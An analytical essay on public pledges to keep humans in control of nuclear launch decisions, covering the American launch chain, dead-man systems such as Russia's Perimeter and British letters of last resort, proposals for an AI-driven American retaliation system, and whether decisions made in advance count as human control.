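# Official commitments to keep humans in nuclear launch decisions

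## How a nuclear launch is ordered, and where the pledges come in

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. Since 2022 the United States, Britain, France and China have promised, in various words, that humans will keep control of some or all of this process. The American Congress has written or proposed similar language for American forces. The governments' promises are political commitments, meaning they are public but not legally binding. Artificial intelligence (AI) prompted most of them. But a state could also use much older equipment to set up a launch that nobody chooses at the time, and whether the promises forbid that depends on their exact wording.

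The pledges differ most in which part of the launch process they cover. Some cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Others also cover the information a leader uses to decide, or the actions that carry out the order. These parts are easiest to tell apart in the American case, because more is public about it than about any other.

### From warning to launch

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces an American launch step by step. Two of its main sources are Robert Kehler, a general who once headed Strategic Command (the command responsible for nuclear forces), and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy official on the staff of the Joint Chiefs. The procedure assumes that missiles are already on their way and the military has to wake the president.

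The process begins with satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket almost at the moment of launch. Ground stations pass the data to warning teams in Colorado, in Omaha and at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, who judge how confident they are that an attack is under way. Ground radars can detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch. The warning network relies on what the military calls dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes as the use of two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. However, a president doesn't have to wait for the second source, and Knight-Boyle thinks one under pressure might not.

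Officers then bring in increasingly senior people until the president joins an emergency conference. If a massive surprise attack seems to be under way, they would probably connect the president at once. Some people with experience of the system describe a direct call to the president's own phone, while Kehler and Weaver describe a fixed procedure through the White House Military Office. Once the conference is connected, the head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the available strikes.

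Planners select the targets for most of those strikes and match weapons to them long before any crisis, following written guidance from the president. Lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict, and Strategic Command revises them continually. The result is the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president in the briefcase known as the football. A former aide to Bill Clinton compared its simplified list of options to a diner's breakfast menu. Planners can put together a new option during a crisis, but they only have time for a small one. Everything from the satellite to the list of options *informs* the decision, and much of it happens in peacetime.

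The *decision* is a single step. As soon as the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the officer in charge at the Pentagon command center convenes a "nuclear decision conference". The president picks a strike, asks for a different one, or waits to see whether the incoming warheads land.

Everything after that carries out the decision. The president reads out a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", which proves the president's identity but does not itself unlock anything. Within about a minute, the command center can turn the order into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews open their safes and compare the codes in the message with their own. On a submarine, the launch reportedly takes four people, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the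 order arrives. Land-based missiles can launch in two minutes. A squadron of 50 has five crews of two officers each, and a crew "votes" for launch by turning its keys together at the set time. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if six of the ten officers refused, and nobody could recall them afterward.

The executing stage therefore involves many deliberate human acts, but the people performing them are there to confirm that the order is genuine and carry it out, not to judge whether nuclear war is a good idea. Guaranteeing that people will turn the keys does not guarantee that a person will make the decision to fire.

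### One person, a few minutes

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to order a nuclear launch. Under this rule, known as sole authority, the president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) derives the power from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief and adds that military advisers must transmit and implement the order. Knight-Boyle puts more weight on tradition, beginning with a 1948 National Security Council paper that left the decision to the president. The Pentagon reaffirmed the rule in 2024.

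Officers must refuse an illegal order. This duty is the main check on a launch order, and it works best when there is time to ask questions. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that if a president called out of the blue to demand a strike, the first response would be to ask what was happening and why they were discussing nuclear weapons.

A president has very little time to decide during an attack. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives flight times to American territory of 30 minutes for long-range missiles and 15 for missiles from submarines stationed nearby. Sending the order takes one minute and the silo crews need two, so a submarine attack leaves at most twelve minutes for detection, assessment, the conference, the briefing and the decision. Knight-Boyle reports expert estimates that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide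 before the ability to respond was at risk, and Ronald Reagan remembered the figure as six.

The decision is rushed because of an option known as launch under attack, which means firing on the basis of a warning while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. Silos are fixed and an attacker knows where they are, so the United States must launch the missiles in them early or risk losing them. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Tom Collina have argued that this arrangement pushes a president towards launching. Knight-Boyle agrees and adds that warning is never certain. Weaver, who is not a critic of the system, concedes that absolute certainty hardly exists. Still, launching under attack is optional, and a president who says nothing has not ordered it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* describes the policy as one in which American forces stand ready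 to launch promptly if they learn of an attack *and* the president authorizes a response.

An enemy might therefore try to stop the president from giving an order. A decapitation strike is an attack meant to do this by killing a country's leaders or cutting their links to the forces. It can work without destroying many weapons. The Arms Control Association describes the American command system as acutely vulnerable, and a missile from a nearby submarine could reach the capital before the conference had finished.

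To ensure that a launch order can still be given after an attack, the United States has multiplied the places it can come from. If the Pentagon command center is destroyed, an airborne command center in a converted Boeing 747 can take over its work. At least one of these aircraft is always ready to take off within minutes. Another aircraft, the E-6B, can relay orders to submarines and bombers, and can itself launch land-based missiles if their control centers are out of action. During the Cold War, presidents also gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal permission of this kind appears to have ended in 1992. It allowed the head of North American air defense to use low-yield weapons against certain attacks if repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders had failed. Submarine crews kept the technical ability to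 launch without outside contact until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded locks. The best-known alternative to the American approach is the Soviet system Perimeter, built to send a retaliatory order after the leadership had died.

### Automation, artificial intelligence and the loop

Even simple machines can take part in this process. Ordinary automation follows rules that people wrote in advance: a timer runs out and closes a switch, a relay passes on a message, or a warning system raises an alarm when two sensors agree. An engineer can read such a rule and say what the device will do in each case the rule covers, provided the parts work. The kind of artificial intelligence that worries most people writing about nuclear weapons today gets its behavior from data. Developers train a model on examples, and it then classifies or recommends in cases nobody spelled out.

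*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing American missile-warning network as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking objects and human operators interpreting the results. Developers are now adding machine-learning software. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. This is AI at the informing stage, and there is a reasonable case for it, since technical faults have caused several false alarms. Agahi worries that a program good at detecting launches may have no information about the political situation that an officer would use to judge whether an attack is plausible.

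How far AI has entered the nuclear system depends on what counts as part of that system. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear operations are a lower priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, with some progress in areas such as the cybersecurity of the command network. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is more alarmed in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, because it also counts intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. It asks what human control means if leaders depend on machine-produced assessments. The two accounts are compatible, because a president can keep every formal power over the decision while AI shapes much of the information that reaches the conference.

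A pledge that restricts "artificial intelligence" may not cover simpler forms of automation. For example, a device that fires when a signal stops arriving needs only a clock and a switch.

People who write about military machines usually describe the human role by its relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, chooses and acts:

- **In the loop:** a step does not happen until a person acts. American missiles stay in their silos until crews turn their keys.
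- **On the loop:** the machine proceeds unless a supervising person stops it. An imaginary launch system that counted down after a warning, and fired unless someone cancelled, would work this way.
- **Out of the loop:** the machine carries the step through, and no person has a part in it or a chance to stop it.

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill from U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, has similar categories for weapons in general. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An "operator-supervised" weapon selects its own targets, but the operator can intervene and stop the engagement. The bill classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, which seems right because, unlike semi-autonomous weapons, they can select and engage a target even if the operator does nothing.

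The labels "in the loop" and "out of the loop" apply to one step at a time, so "a human in the loop" is an incomplete description unless it specifies the step. Nobody approves each infrared reading before a satellite sends it down, so humans have been out of the loop at that step for decades. Later in the same launch sequence, humans are in the loop because a human decides whether to launch and humans turn the keys.

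### The pledges, 2022 to 2026

Two worries recur in the public case for these commitments. One is that false or corrupted data could "poison" an AI-assisted command system and cause a hasty launch, as many experts, including former military officials, have warned, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The other is that rival powers might automate their launch decisions. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits the American and Chinese leaders' 2024 statement with easing concern that major nuclear powers might consider doing so. The statement was China's first of the kind, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). The Congressional Budget Office estimates that maintaining and modernizing the American command network will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Much of the network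 is being replaced, so the United States currently faces the choice of what to automate.

The texts are of several kinds. The American pledge of October 2022 appears in a Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public account of nuclear strategy, policy and forces. The Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) summarizes it. Congress has worked through defense bills, and Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covers their recent progress. Other states have made demands of the nuclear powers in two further texts. One is a General Assembly resolution, for which the United Nations recorded the vote, and the other is an appeal covered by the American radio station WGAU in *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

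| Date | Who | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Joint paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, promising "human control and involvement" | Conference working paper 70 |
| 27 October 2022 | United States | Nuclear Posture Review, promising a human "in the loop" | Congressional Research Service; Congressional Research Service |
| 2023 | Members of Congress from both parties | Bill to keep AI out of the launch decision | Liang |
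| 16 November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Statement in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | New Hampshire Public Radio |
| December 2024 | United States Congress | Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025, a statement of policy on AI and nuclear safeguards | Congressional Research Service |
| 1 December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command systems, adopted by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions | United Nations |
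| 2 June 2026 | Senator Gillibrand | Bill that would ban AI from nuclear targeting | Liang |
| 10 June 2026 | Senate Armed Services Committee | Draft defense act for fiscal year 2027, barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Liang |
| December 2026 | 75 states committed to abolishing nuclear weapons | Call on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control | WGAU |

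## Dead-man designs: when silence permits launch

A dead-man design is one in which the absence of a human signal permits or causes a step towards launch. The name comes from the railways, where some trains brake automatically if the driver lets go of a handle. Unlike the train's brake, which is a safety measure, a nuclear dead-man design brings weapons closer to firing when the leader is lost. It is meant to discourage a decapitation strike, since an enemy gains little by killing a country's leaders if retaliation follows anyway.

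Dead-man designs differ in who arms the system and when. Switching it on only in a crisis, rather than leaving it on all year, limits the time in which it can go wrong. Designs also differ in what they count as silence, which might be a dead telephone line, a routine message that fails to arrive, or an officer who does not press a cancel button. Some require further evidence, usually nuclear explosions on home soil, and some wait in case contact returns. The result may be a launch, or only a transfer of authority to someone else, who then has to decide whether to launch.

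### Bombers that turned back

The opposite arrangement is positive control, under which nuclear forces hold back unless they receive a valid order to proceed. Strategic Air Command adopted it for American bombers in the late 1950s. Bombers on the ground were easy targets, so commanders wanted them in the air at the first sign of an attack, but radar was likely to produce false alarms. The Air Force's chief of staff described a solution called "Fail Safe" in a top-secret 1958 paper, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published as *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. Crews would fly to a set point on their route and turn for home unless they had received the "go" word. In tests, the word reached 95% of the aircraft. The chief of staff had already told Strategic Air Command to launch its alert bombers automatically in an emergency, because taking off did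 not commit them to an attack.

In a real war, the other 5% of crews would have missed a genuine order and flown home with their bombs. Under positive control, the Air Force accepted some failures of that kind because it preferred them to an attack that nobody ordered.

Crews ordered to proceed still had to verify the order with their base, guard against a decoy message and then wait for another confirmation, according to *Time* magazine's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, an account from the same period. Commanders could call them back at any point before the bombs fell. President Eisenhower approved the system in 1958, according to Burr's *Launch on Warning* (2001). Between September and December of that year, Strategic Air Command tested it with nuclear-armed B-52s that flew around the clock from a base in Maine. Headquarters sent the crews frequent radio messages that needed no answer,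 according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that gets secret records released. Only a different type of message would have committed them to combat.

Since nobody can recall a missile, positive control over missiles has to do all its work before launch.

Positive control governs what crews do when they receive no order, but not who may send one. If a general has permission to send the "go" word when communication from Washington stops, the crews are under positive control while the command above them is a dead-man design. Strategic Air Command had both arrangements by the end of the 1950s.

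### Four designs

Most dead-man systems that states have built or writers have proposed follow one of four designs, and readers can check a promise of human control against each.

| Design | How it works | What people must do, after the silence begins, for a launch to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic launch | Loss of contact with leaders, with or without signs of attack, fires the weapons | Nothing |
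| Veto window | On warning of attack, the system will launch after a set time unless a human cancels | Nothing |
| Delegation on silence | Loss of contact passes launch authority to lower-ranking people | Decide to launch, and give the order |
| Sealed orders | A leader writes instructions in advance, which a commander opens and follows if the leadership falls silent | Open the instructions and carry them out |

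In an automatic launch, humans are out of the loop once somebody has armed the system. A veto window puts a human on the loop. Delegation and sealed orders keep people in the loop at the moment of launch, although a commander with sealed orders may have no say in their content.

With a veto window, missiles launch unless the president stops them within a set time. A president who is asleep, cut off from communications or still arguing with advisers would therefore permit a launch just as a dead one would. If the window is ten minutes and the president needs eleven, the missiles launch. No state has publicly admitted building such a system, but one is easy to imagine, given how little time an American president would have to decide.

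None of the four needs artificial intelligence, and sealed orders need only paper.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building an automatic launch system. Western writers call the Soviet system the Dead Hand or Perimeter, often interchangeably. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026), who has studied Russian nuclear forces for decades, distinguishes the two. He uses "Dead Hand" for a general approach to command that the Soviet Union developed and Russia apparently still follows. Perimeter is one of several communication systems that support this approach.

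The approach grew out of a decision to retaliate only after an attack had landed. An earlier paper, Podvig (2025), *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the procedure:

1. **Warning.** The early-warning system raises an alarm. Once the General Staff's command center has validated it, the duty officer connects the political and military leaders in a conference call.
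2. **Arming.** If they agree, the leaders use their "nuclear suitcases" to send a *preliminary command*. In peacetime the equipment is physically incapable of carrying out a launch order, and this command makes it capable. It is not itself an order to launch.
3. **Waiting.** The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally in the form of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Leaders who are still alive can then order a launch or choose not to.
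4. **Silence.** The preliminary command also authorizes at least one reserve command post to issue the launch order. Before doing so, the post must confirm the explosions and establish that it has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central post.
5. **Transmission.** Perimeter's command missiles, which carry radio equipment instead of warheads, fly over the country and broadcast the order. Missiles that have survived in their silos then launch automatically, without their crews.

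This let Soviet leaders respond to an uncertain warning by sending the preliminary command and waiting, instead of choosing at once between launching and losing the ability to launch. Podvig thinks that, for this reason, they would not have found the preliminary command especially hard to give. They could also retaliate after heavy losses. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, and thought those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

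The accounts conflict over what the people in the reserve post were there to do in step 4. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), by an American specialist in nuclear command, brought the system to public attention. It described a Soviet test of November 1984 in which a communications rocket relayed a launch order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka. In a real war, electronic devices would register the explosions and the break in communications, then put together the launch order. Blair wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures", and that the rest was "totally automated".

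Blair's source was Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) reports that Yarynich later corrected this account, saying that the people in the bunker made the final decision. The two men agreed that the relay from rocket to missile was automatic, but differed on whether the people in the bunker operated the equipment or decided whether to use it.

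The journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* is the best-known history of the system. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, quote Hoffman's description of Perimeter as "ultrafast and automated" once the Soviet leadership had given the order. That description fits either account, since it concerns speed after arming. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, agree with Yarynich, describing a system that automatically delegated launch authority to a lower-level official.

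The best evidence of how the Soviet Union ran its retaliatory system is a 1980s memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for the defense industry. Belyakov complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched the system to automatic mode only during a "threatening period" and told the enemy they had done so. Podvig concludes that the Soviet system never operated in this mode. The inference seems sound, because an official would hardly complain that people were neglecting an idea already in use. The memorandum does not show what the equipment could do, but Podvig writes that the ability to run automatically already existed in the 1980s. The Soviet Union may therefore have had a system that could work without a final human decision but never used it that way.

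### What Russia has now

Russian officers have said for years that the system is still in service. In 2011 the commander of the missile forces said it was on "combat duty", according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that it was working and had "even been improved". Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes the remark and adds that it is unclear what Yesin meant by "improved".

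In September 2026, several outlets reported on a bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on military procurement records. Marina Yesina (2026) relayed the findings in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the Russian government's newspaper. She wrote that large amounts of building material had gone to the site between 2018 and 2024, and called Perimeter a system of "automatic" retaliation.

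Podvig accepts that Russia has carried out a major upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated", because a chronology of the site shows that it never closed. Russian commentators say the same. Alexander Kazakov, a member of a Russian foreign-policy council, insisted that Perimeter runs around the clock and had never been switched off, Nikolai Belkin (2026) reported for the state news site Vesti. In another Vesti report, by Elizaveta Tyulyubaeva (2026), the military commentator Colonel Mikhail Khodarenok said that Perimeter will set off Russia's strategic forces when both the leadership is out of contact and the enemy has already struck Russian territory. Those are the Soviet conditions, but he did not say whether an officer would still have to decide.

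The most specific statement comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on the upgrade after 2005. He wrote that the system can now work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. According to Khodorkovsky, an exiled businessman and opponent of the Kremlin, a person makes the final decision in automated mode, while in automatic mode the sequence can proceed without a person after the leadership has switched the system on. Khalin's work on the upgrade makes him a good source on what the system can do, but nothing in the public record shows that Russia has ever put it into automatic mode, or that it has ruled this out.

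Podvig doubts that it makes much practical difference whether an officer deep in a mountain sees a red light and turns a key or the signal goes straight to the key's circuit. If the officer's job is to turn the key whenever the light comes on, the result is nearly the same. Podvig worries more about automation earlier in the process, when people assess the warning data and leaders issue the preliminary command.

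Podvig gives a counterexample in which the Soviet missile forces' command center sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness. The others recognized the error, partly because they had other reasons to think there was no war. Officers who had lost contact with Moscow and detected nuclear explosions would have less reason for doubt, though they could still hesitate or keep trying to reach somebody.

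Perimeter therefore fits two of the four designs. It is delegation on silence when an officer is free to refuse, and automatic launch when it runs in automatic mode, although that mode requires explosions as well as silence. An outsider looking at the bunker could not tell which design was in use.

### Eisenhower's advance permission

Blair pointed out that the United States had "its own version of the doomsday machine", with less equipment and more people authorized to launch. President Eisenhower set up this arrangement, which historians call predelegation. He signed a general authorization in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions to commanders in late 1959. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command among those given this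 authority.

Commanders' authority depended on the kind of attack. If Soviet strategic forces struck the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to attack Soviet territory, according to the National Security Archive. If Soviet forces attacked American troops overseas, commanders could use nuclear weapons against the attackers but could not automatically strike the Soviet Union itself. In both cases, a commander had to make every effort to consult the president first, as far as the command's survival allowed. Burr notes that the instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear attacks on American forces from conventional ones, so a successful tank offensive in West Germany could have led an American general to start a nuclear war.

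Eisenhower worried about delegating launch authority and tightened the wording of the instructions several times. At a meeting in 1958 he objected that giving the power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. The version for Strategic Air Command, published by the Office of the Historian as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, required commanders to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". The permission lapsed once commanders could reach the president or a successor.

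The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* allowed the commander to assume from silence that the United States had been attacked, but only after establishing that communications were impossible. The commander had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them all. Censors have removed much of the surrounding text, which may contain other conditions.

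Under this arrangement, silence gave people the authority to launch, and no machine was involved. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept essentially the same instructions. When predelegation came up in the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed, and he did not correct the record after an adviser suggested making a statement.

### Letters of last resort

By long custom, each new British prime minister writes sealed orders by hand to the commanders of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander would open it only after an attack had apparently destroyed the British government and cut off contact with anyone entitled to give orders. The instructions are secret, and officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. The options are widely reported to include telling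 the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgment, or to join an allied navy.

When communications go silent, the commander opens the prime minister's letter, which may contain an order not to fire. If the letter leaves the choice to the commander, it is a form of delegation. Either way, the prime minister has to write it without knowing who has attacked, how badly or why, which raises the question of whether such an order is still a human decision when someone carries it out.

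### Proposals for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system of its own, and they have since made the case again. They say new Russian and Chinese weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and cruise missiles that radar can hardly detect, could leave a president with at most six minutes to respond. In their view, an enemy who thought a president could not respond in time might be tempted to attack.

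They considered other options. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, but that would mean accepting enormous numbers of deaths and perhaps the loss of the leadership. It could plan to strike first if intelligence warned of a coming attack, an idea they called antithetical to American values. Or it could place its own missiles close to its rivals, so that both sides had equally little time to respond and more reason to negotiate. Their last option was a command system based on AI. The president would decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of attack. The software would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces.

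This would leave the president an important role before a war but none that they specify during one, and they describe no step at which the president could cancel. Elsewhere they are more cautious, writing that AI is perhaps best placed to *assist* humans in detecting an attack and picking a planned option. They also say that whether the country builds the system is not their main concern, as long as it deals with the shrinking time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) summed up their plan as giving AI control of the launch button, which fits their bolder passages but leaves out these qualifications.

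By their own account, the system would go well beyond a dead-man switch. Under Perimeter, no one else can act until the leaders have disappeared. Their system would respond to its own assessment of an incoming attack, and as they describe it, it could fire while the president was alive and on the telephone. This is close to an automatic launch, since it doesn't require the leaders to be silent. If the president had a chance to cancel, the design would become a veto window.

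O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the danger was not new. A Russian glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary long-range missile on a long flight, so it gives a president more time, and submarines off the American coast have been able to threaten Washington with cruise missiles for decades. O'Brien also argued that an enemy has a strong incentive to feed false data to American sensors before a war, and may destroy the sensors and communications on which the system depends once fighting begins. Designers could make the software ignore such disruption, but then it might also ignore a real decapitation strike, the kind of attack it is meant to answer.

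O'Brien also doubted that software could handle ambiguous data as well as people do. That objection is weaker now because AI has improved greatly since 2019. The reply's point about missing and falsified data has held up better, because even an excellent analyst can reach a wrong conclusion from a false report.

O'Brien's alternatives include mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and sending American submarines to sea with a letter of last resort. The letter would be a dead-man design, but O'Brien objects to a machine making the decision, not to a system that prepares for a leader's silence. Schwartz and Horowitz raise a different concern, that a state might automate its launches to make its threats more believable when it is the aggressor. A survey experiment gives this concern some support.

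### How much silence proves

Any dead-man design has to infer an attack from indirect signs, and the inference can fail. The research organization RAND studied how nuclear war might start by accident, and in one of its three main scenarios, Russia's Dead Hand falsely indicates an attack. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an *unauthorized* launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But a system can follow every rule and have every authorization it needs, and still be wrong about what has happened.

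A simple calculation shows how, using invented numbers. Suppose the chance of a decapitating attack in a given month is 1 in 1,000, and that such an attack silences the leadership 90% of the time. Suppose also that in 1 out of every 200 months without an attack, something innocent causes an equally complete silence, such as a storm, a software fault or a cut cable. When silence falls, the chance that an attack has caused it is

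(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.005) ≈ 0.15

Out of a million such months, 1,000 contain an attack, and silence follows in 900 of them. In the other 999,000 months, silence has an innocent cause 4,995 times. An automatic launch that relied on silence alone would therefore be wrong more than five times out of six. Silence raises the probability of an attack about 150-fold, but attacks are so rare that an innocent explanation is still more likely.

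The system could also include a sensor for nuclear explosions. In 1960, a US National Security Council board called for a reliable "bomb alarm system" to confirm actual hits, as Burr recounts in *Launch on Warning*. An imaginary sensor might detect 95% of real attacks and give a false alarm in 1 in every 1,000 innocent silences. If its false alarms are unrelated to whatever cut the communications, silence and an alarm together make an attack more than 99% likely.

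That condition is easy to overlook. A power failure might both cut the telephone lines and make the sensor report an explosion. The table shows what happens as such common causes become more frequent.

| What the system has registered | Real attacks | Innocent events | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence alone | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Silence and a sensor alarm, with no common cause | 855 | 5 | 99% |
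| The same, but 1 in 50 innocent silences also sets off the sensor | 855 | 105 | 89% |
| The same, but 1 in 5 does | 855 | 1,003 | 46% |
| The same, but every one does | 855 | 4,995 | 15% |

Independent sources can prevent a mistake. During Jimmy Carter's presidency, a warning system reported 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles because someone had put a training tape into one of its computers. According to Burr, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to telephone the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no attack. If all the systems had relied on that computer, they would all have reported the same false attack.

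Waiting before acting also helps, even without a sensor. If nine out of ten innocent silences end within an hour, waiting that long raises the chance that an attack caused the silence from 15% to 64%. But the enemy can go on destroying weapons during that hour. Arming the system only in a crisis may help less than expected, because a crisis brings jamming, hacking and overloaded networks as well as a higher risk of attack. If attacks and innocent silences both become ten times as likely, the chance that an attack caused a given silence is still about 15%.

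Some common causes involve no malfunction. A conventional war could destroy communications and damage sensors together, as O'Brien warned. A single nuclear weapon could also explode by accident near the capital. The leaders would fall silent and the sensor would correctly detect an explosion, even though nobody had attacked. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate after a single explosion, assuming it was an accident. An officer in a reserve command post could reach the same conclusion, but an automatic system would refrain from launching only if its designers had anticipated that case.

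## Whether a decision made in advance counts as human control

A government could set up any of these four designs and still maintain that a human decides. The leader made the decision early, it would say, and the equipment only carries it out. The argument runs as follows:

1. The pledges require a human to decide on the use of nuclear weapons.
2. A leader who arms a dead-man system decides that a launch shall follow under stated conditions.
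3. So a launch under those conditions keeps the pledge.

If a decision made in advance counts as human control, a state can promise human control and build an automatic launch system without contradicting itself. The argument deserves to be taken seriously because every launch order takes effect after the person giving it has decided. An American president's part ends when the order goes out, well before the warheads land. Few people would say that missiles in flight are outside human control merely because nobody can recall them. A dead-man system lengthens the gap between decision and effect to hours or months, and makes the launch depend on something that has not happened when the decision is made.

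### What the pledges ask for

Premise 1 fits some pledges better than others. In February 2026, India's foreign secretary said that decisions about nuclear weapons "will remain under human control", according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. In these statements, neither country specified when the human has to be involved.

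The timing matters because a person makes a decision at one moment but holds control over a period, and can lose it. If a state promises only that a human will make the decision, a leader who decides in advance keeps the promise even if they die before the launch. If it promises that the decision will *remain* under human control, it is fair to ask who controlled it in the last hour before launch. Russia's wording is looser still. Arming the system is decisive in one sense, since nothing would launch without it.

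Premise 1 also needs limits. If any earlier human decision were enough, no automated launch could violate a pledge of human control, because someone always has to build the machine and switch it on. Even a computer that decided by itself to start a war would be allowed if an official had installed it. A defender of advance decisions therefore has to add that the person must have the authority to order a launch and must state the conditions for it, and that the launch must meet those conditions.

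### Six hours

Suppose that during a crisis, a president arms a system that will automatically launch missiles if it loses contact with the president for an hour. Five hours later, the president decides that arming it was a mistake and phones to cancel, but the link fails before anyone answers, and the missiles launch an hour later.

The president made the only decision to launch, at hour 0. For the next five hours, the president could have stopped the launch by disarming the system, but after that nobody could. By the time the missiles left their silos, the president opposed the launch.

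The answers change if the story does.

| What happens at hour 5 | Who decided, and when | Who could still have stopped the launch |
|---|---|---|
| The president has a change of mind, then loses the link | The president, at hour 0, but no longer wants it | Nobody |
| An attack kills the president, who never had second thoughts | The president, at hour 0 | Nobody |
| A construction crew cuts the cable by accident | The president, at hour 0, with an enemy attack in mind | Nobody, unless an engineer restores the link within the hour |
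| The link fails, but a duty officer must turn a key before anything launches | The president, at hour 0, and the officer at hour 6 if free to refuse | The officer |

In the first three cases the equipment does exactly the same thing, because all it registers is an hour of silence.

The argument that a decision made in advance counts as human control is most convincing when the president is dead. Courts enforce wills even though the people who wrote them are no longer in control, and often even if the writer had meant to change an old will. But a will takes effect only after someone has established that the writer has died, whereas an automatic system triggered by a lack of communication would act without that confirmation. A mistake over a will can also usually be corrected, unlike a mistaken nuclear launch.

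The accident with the cable exposes a gap in premise 2. Whether the launch fell under the "stated conditions" depends on how the president stated them. The launch met the conditions if the instruction was to launch after an hour's silence, but not if it was to launch after an attack that left the president unreachable, because there was no attack. A president would almost certainly mean the second, but engineers have to build a system that responds to something equipment can detect, in this case silence.

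### Three accounts of control

One view is that the president controlled the launch at hour 6, because control belongs to whoever wrote the rule. The president chose the conditions and the response, nobody else altered them, and the system applied them. On this view, the president was in control in every row of the table. This matches how people assign responsibility, since nobody would accept "the machine did it" as an excuse from the person who armed it. But it also means that the president was in control of the launch at hour 5, while trying to stop it over a dead telephone.

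Another answer is that a person controls something only while they can still change it. By this standard, the president lost control when the link failed. One objection is that the power to change course always runs out eventually, as it does for an ordinary launch order once the missiles are in the air. But with an ordinary order, the president can still change course after the event that calls for a decision. In a dead-man design, that event is the loss of contact, which also takes away the president's power to cancel the launch.

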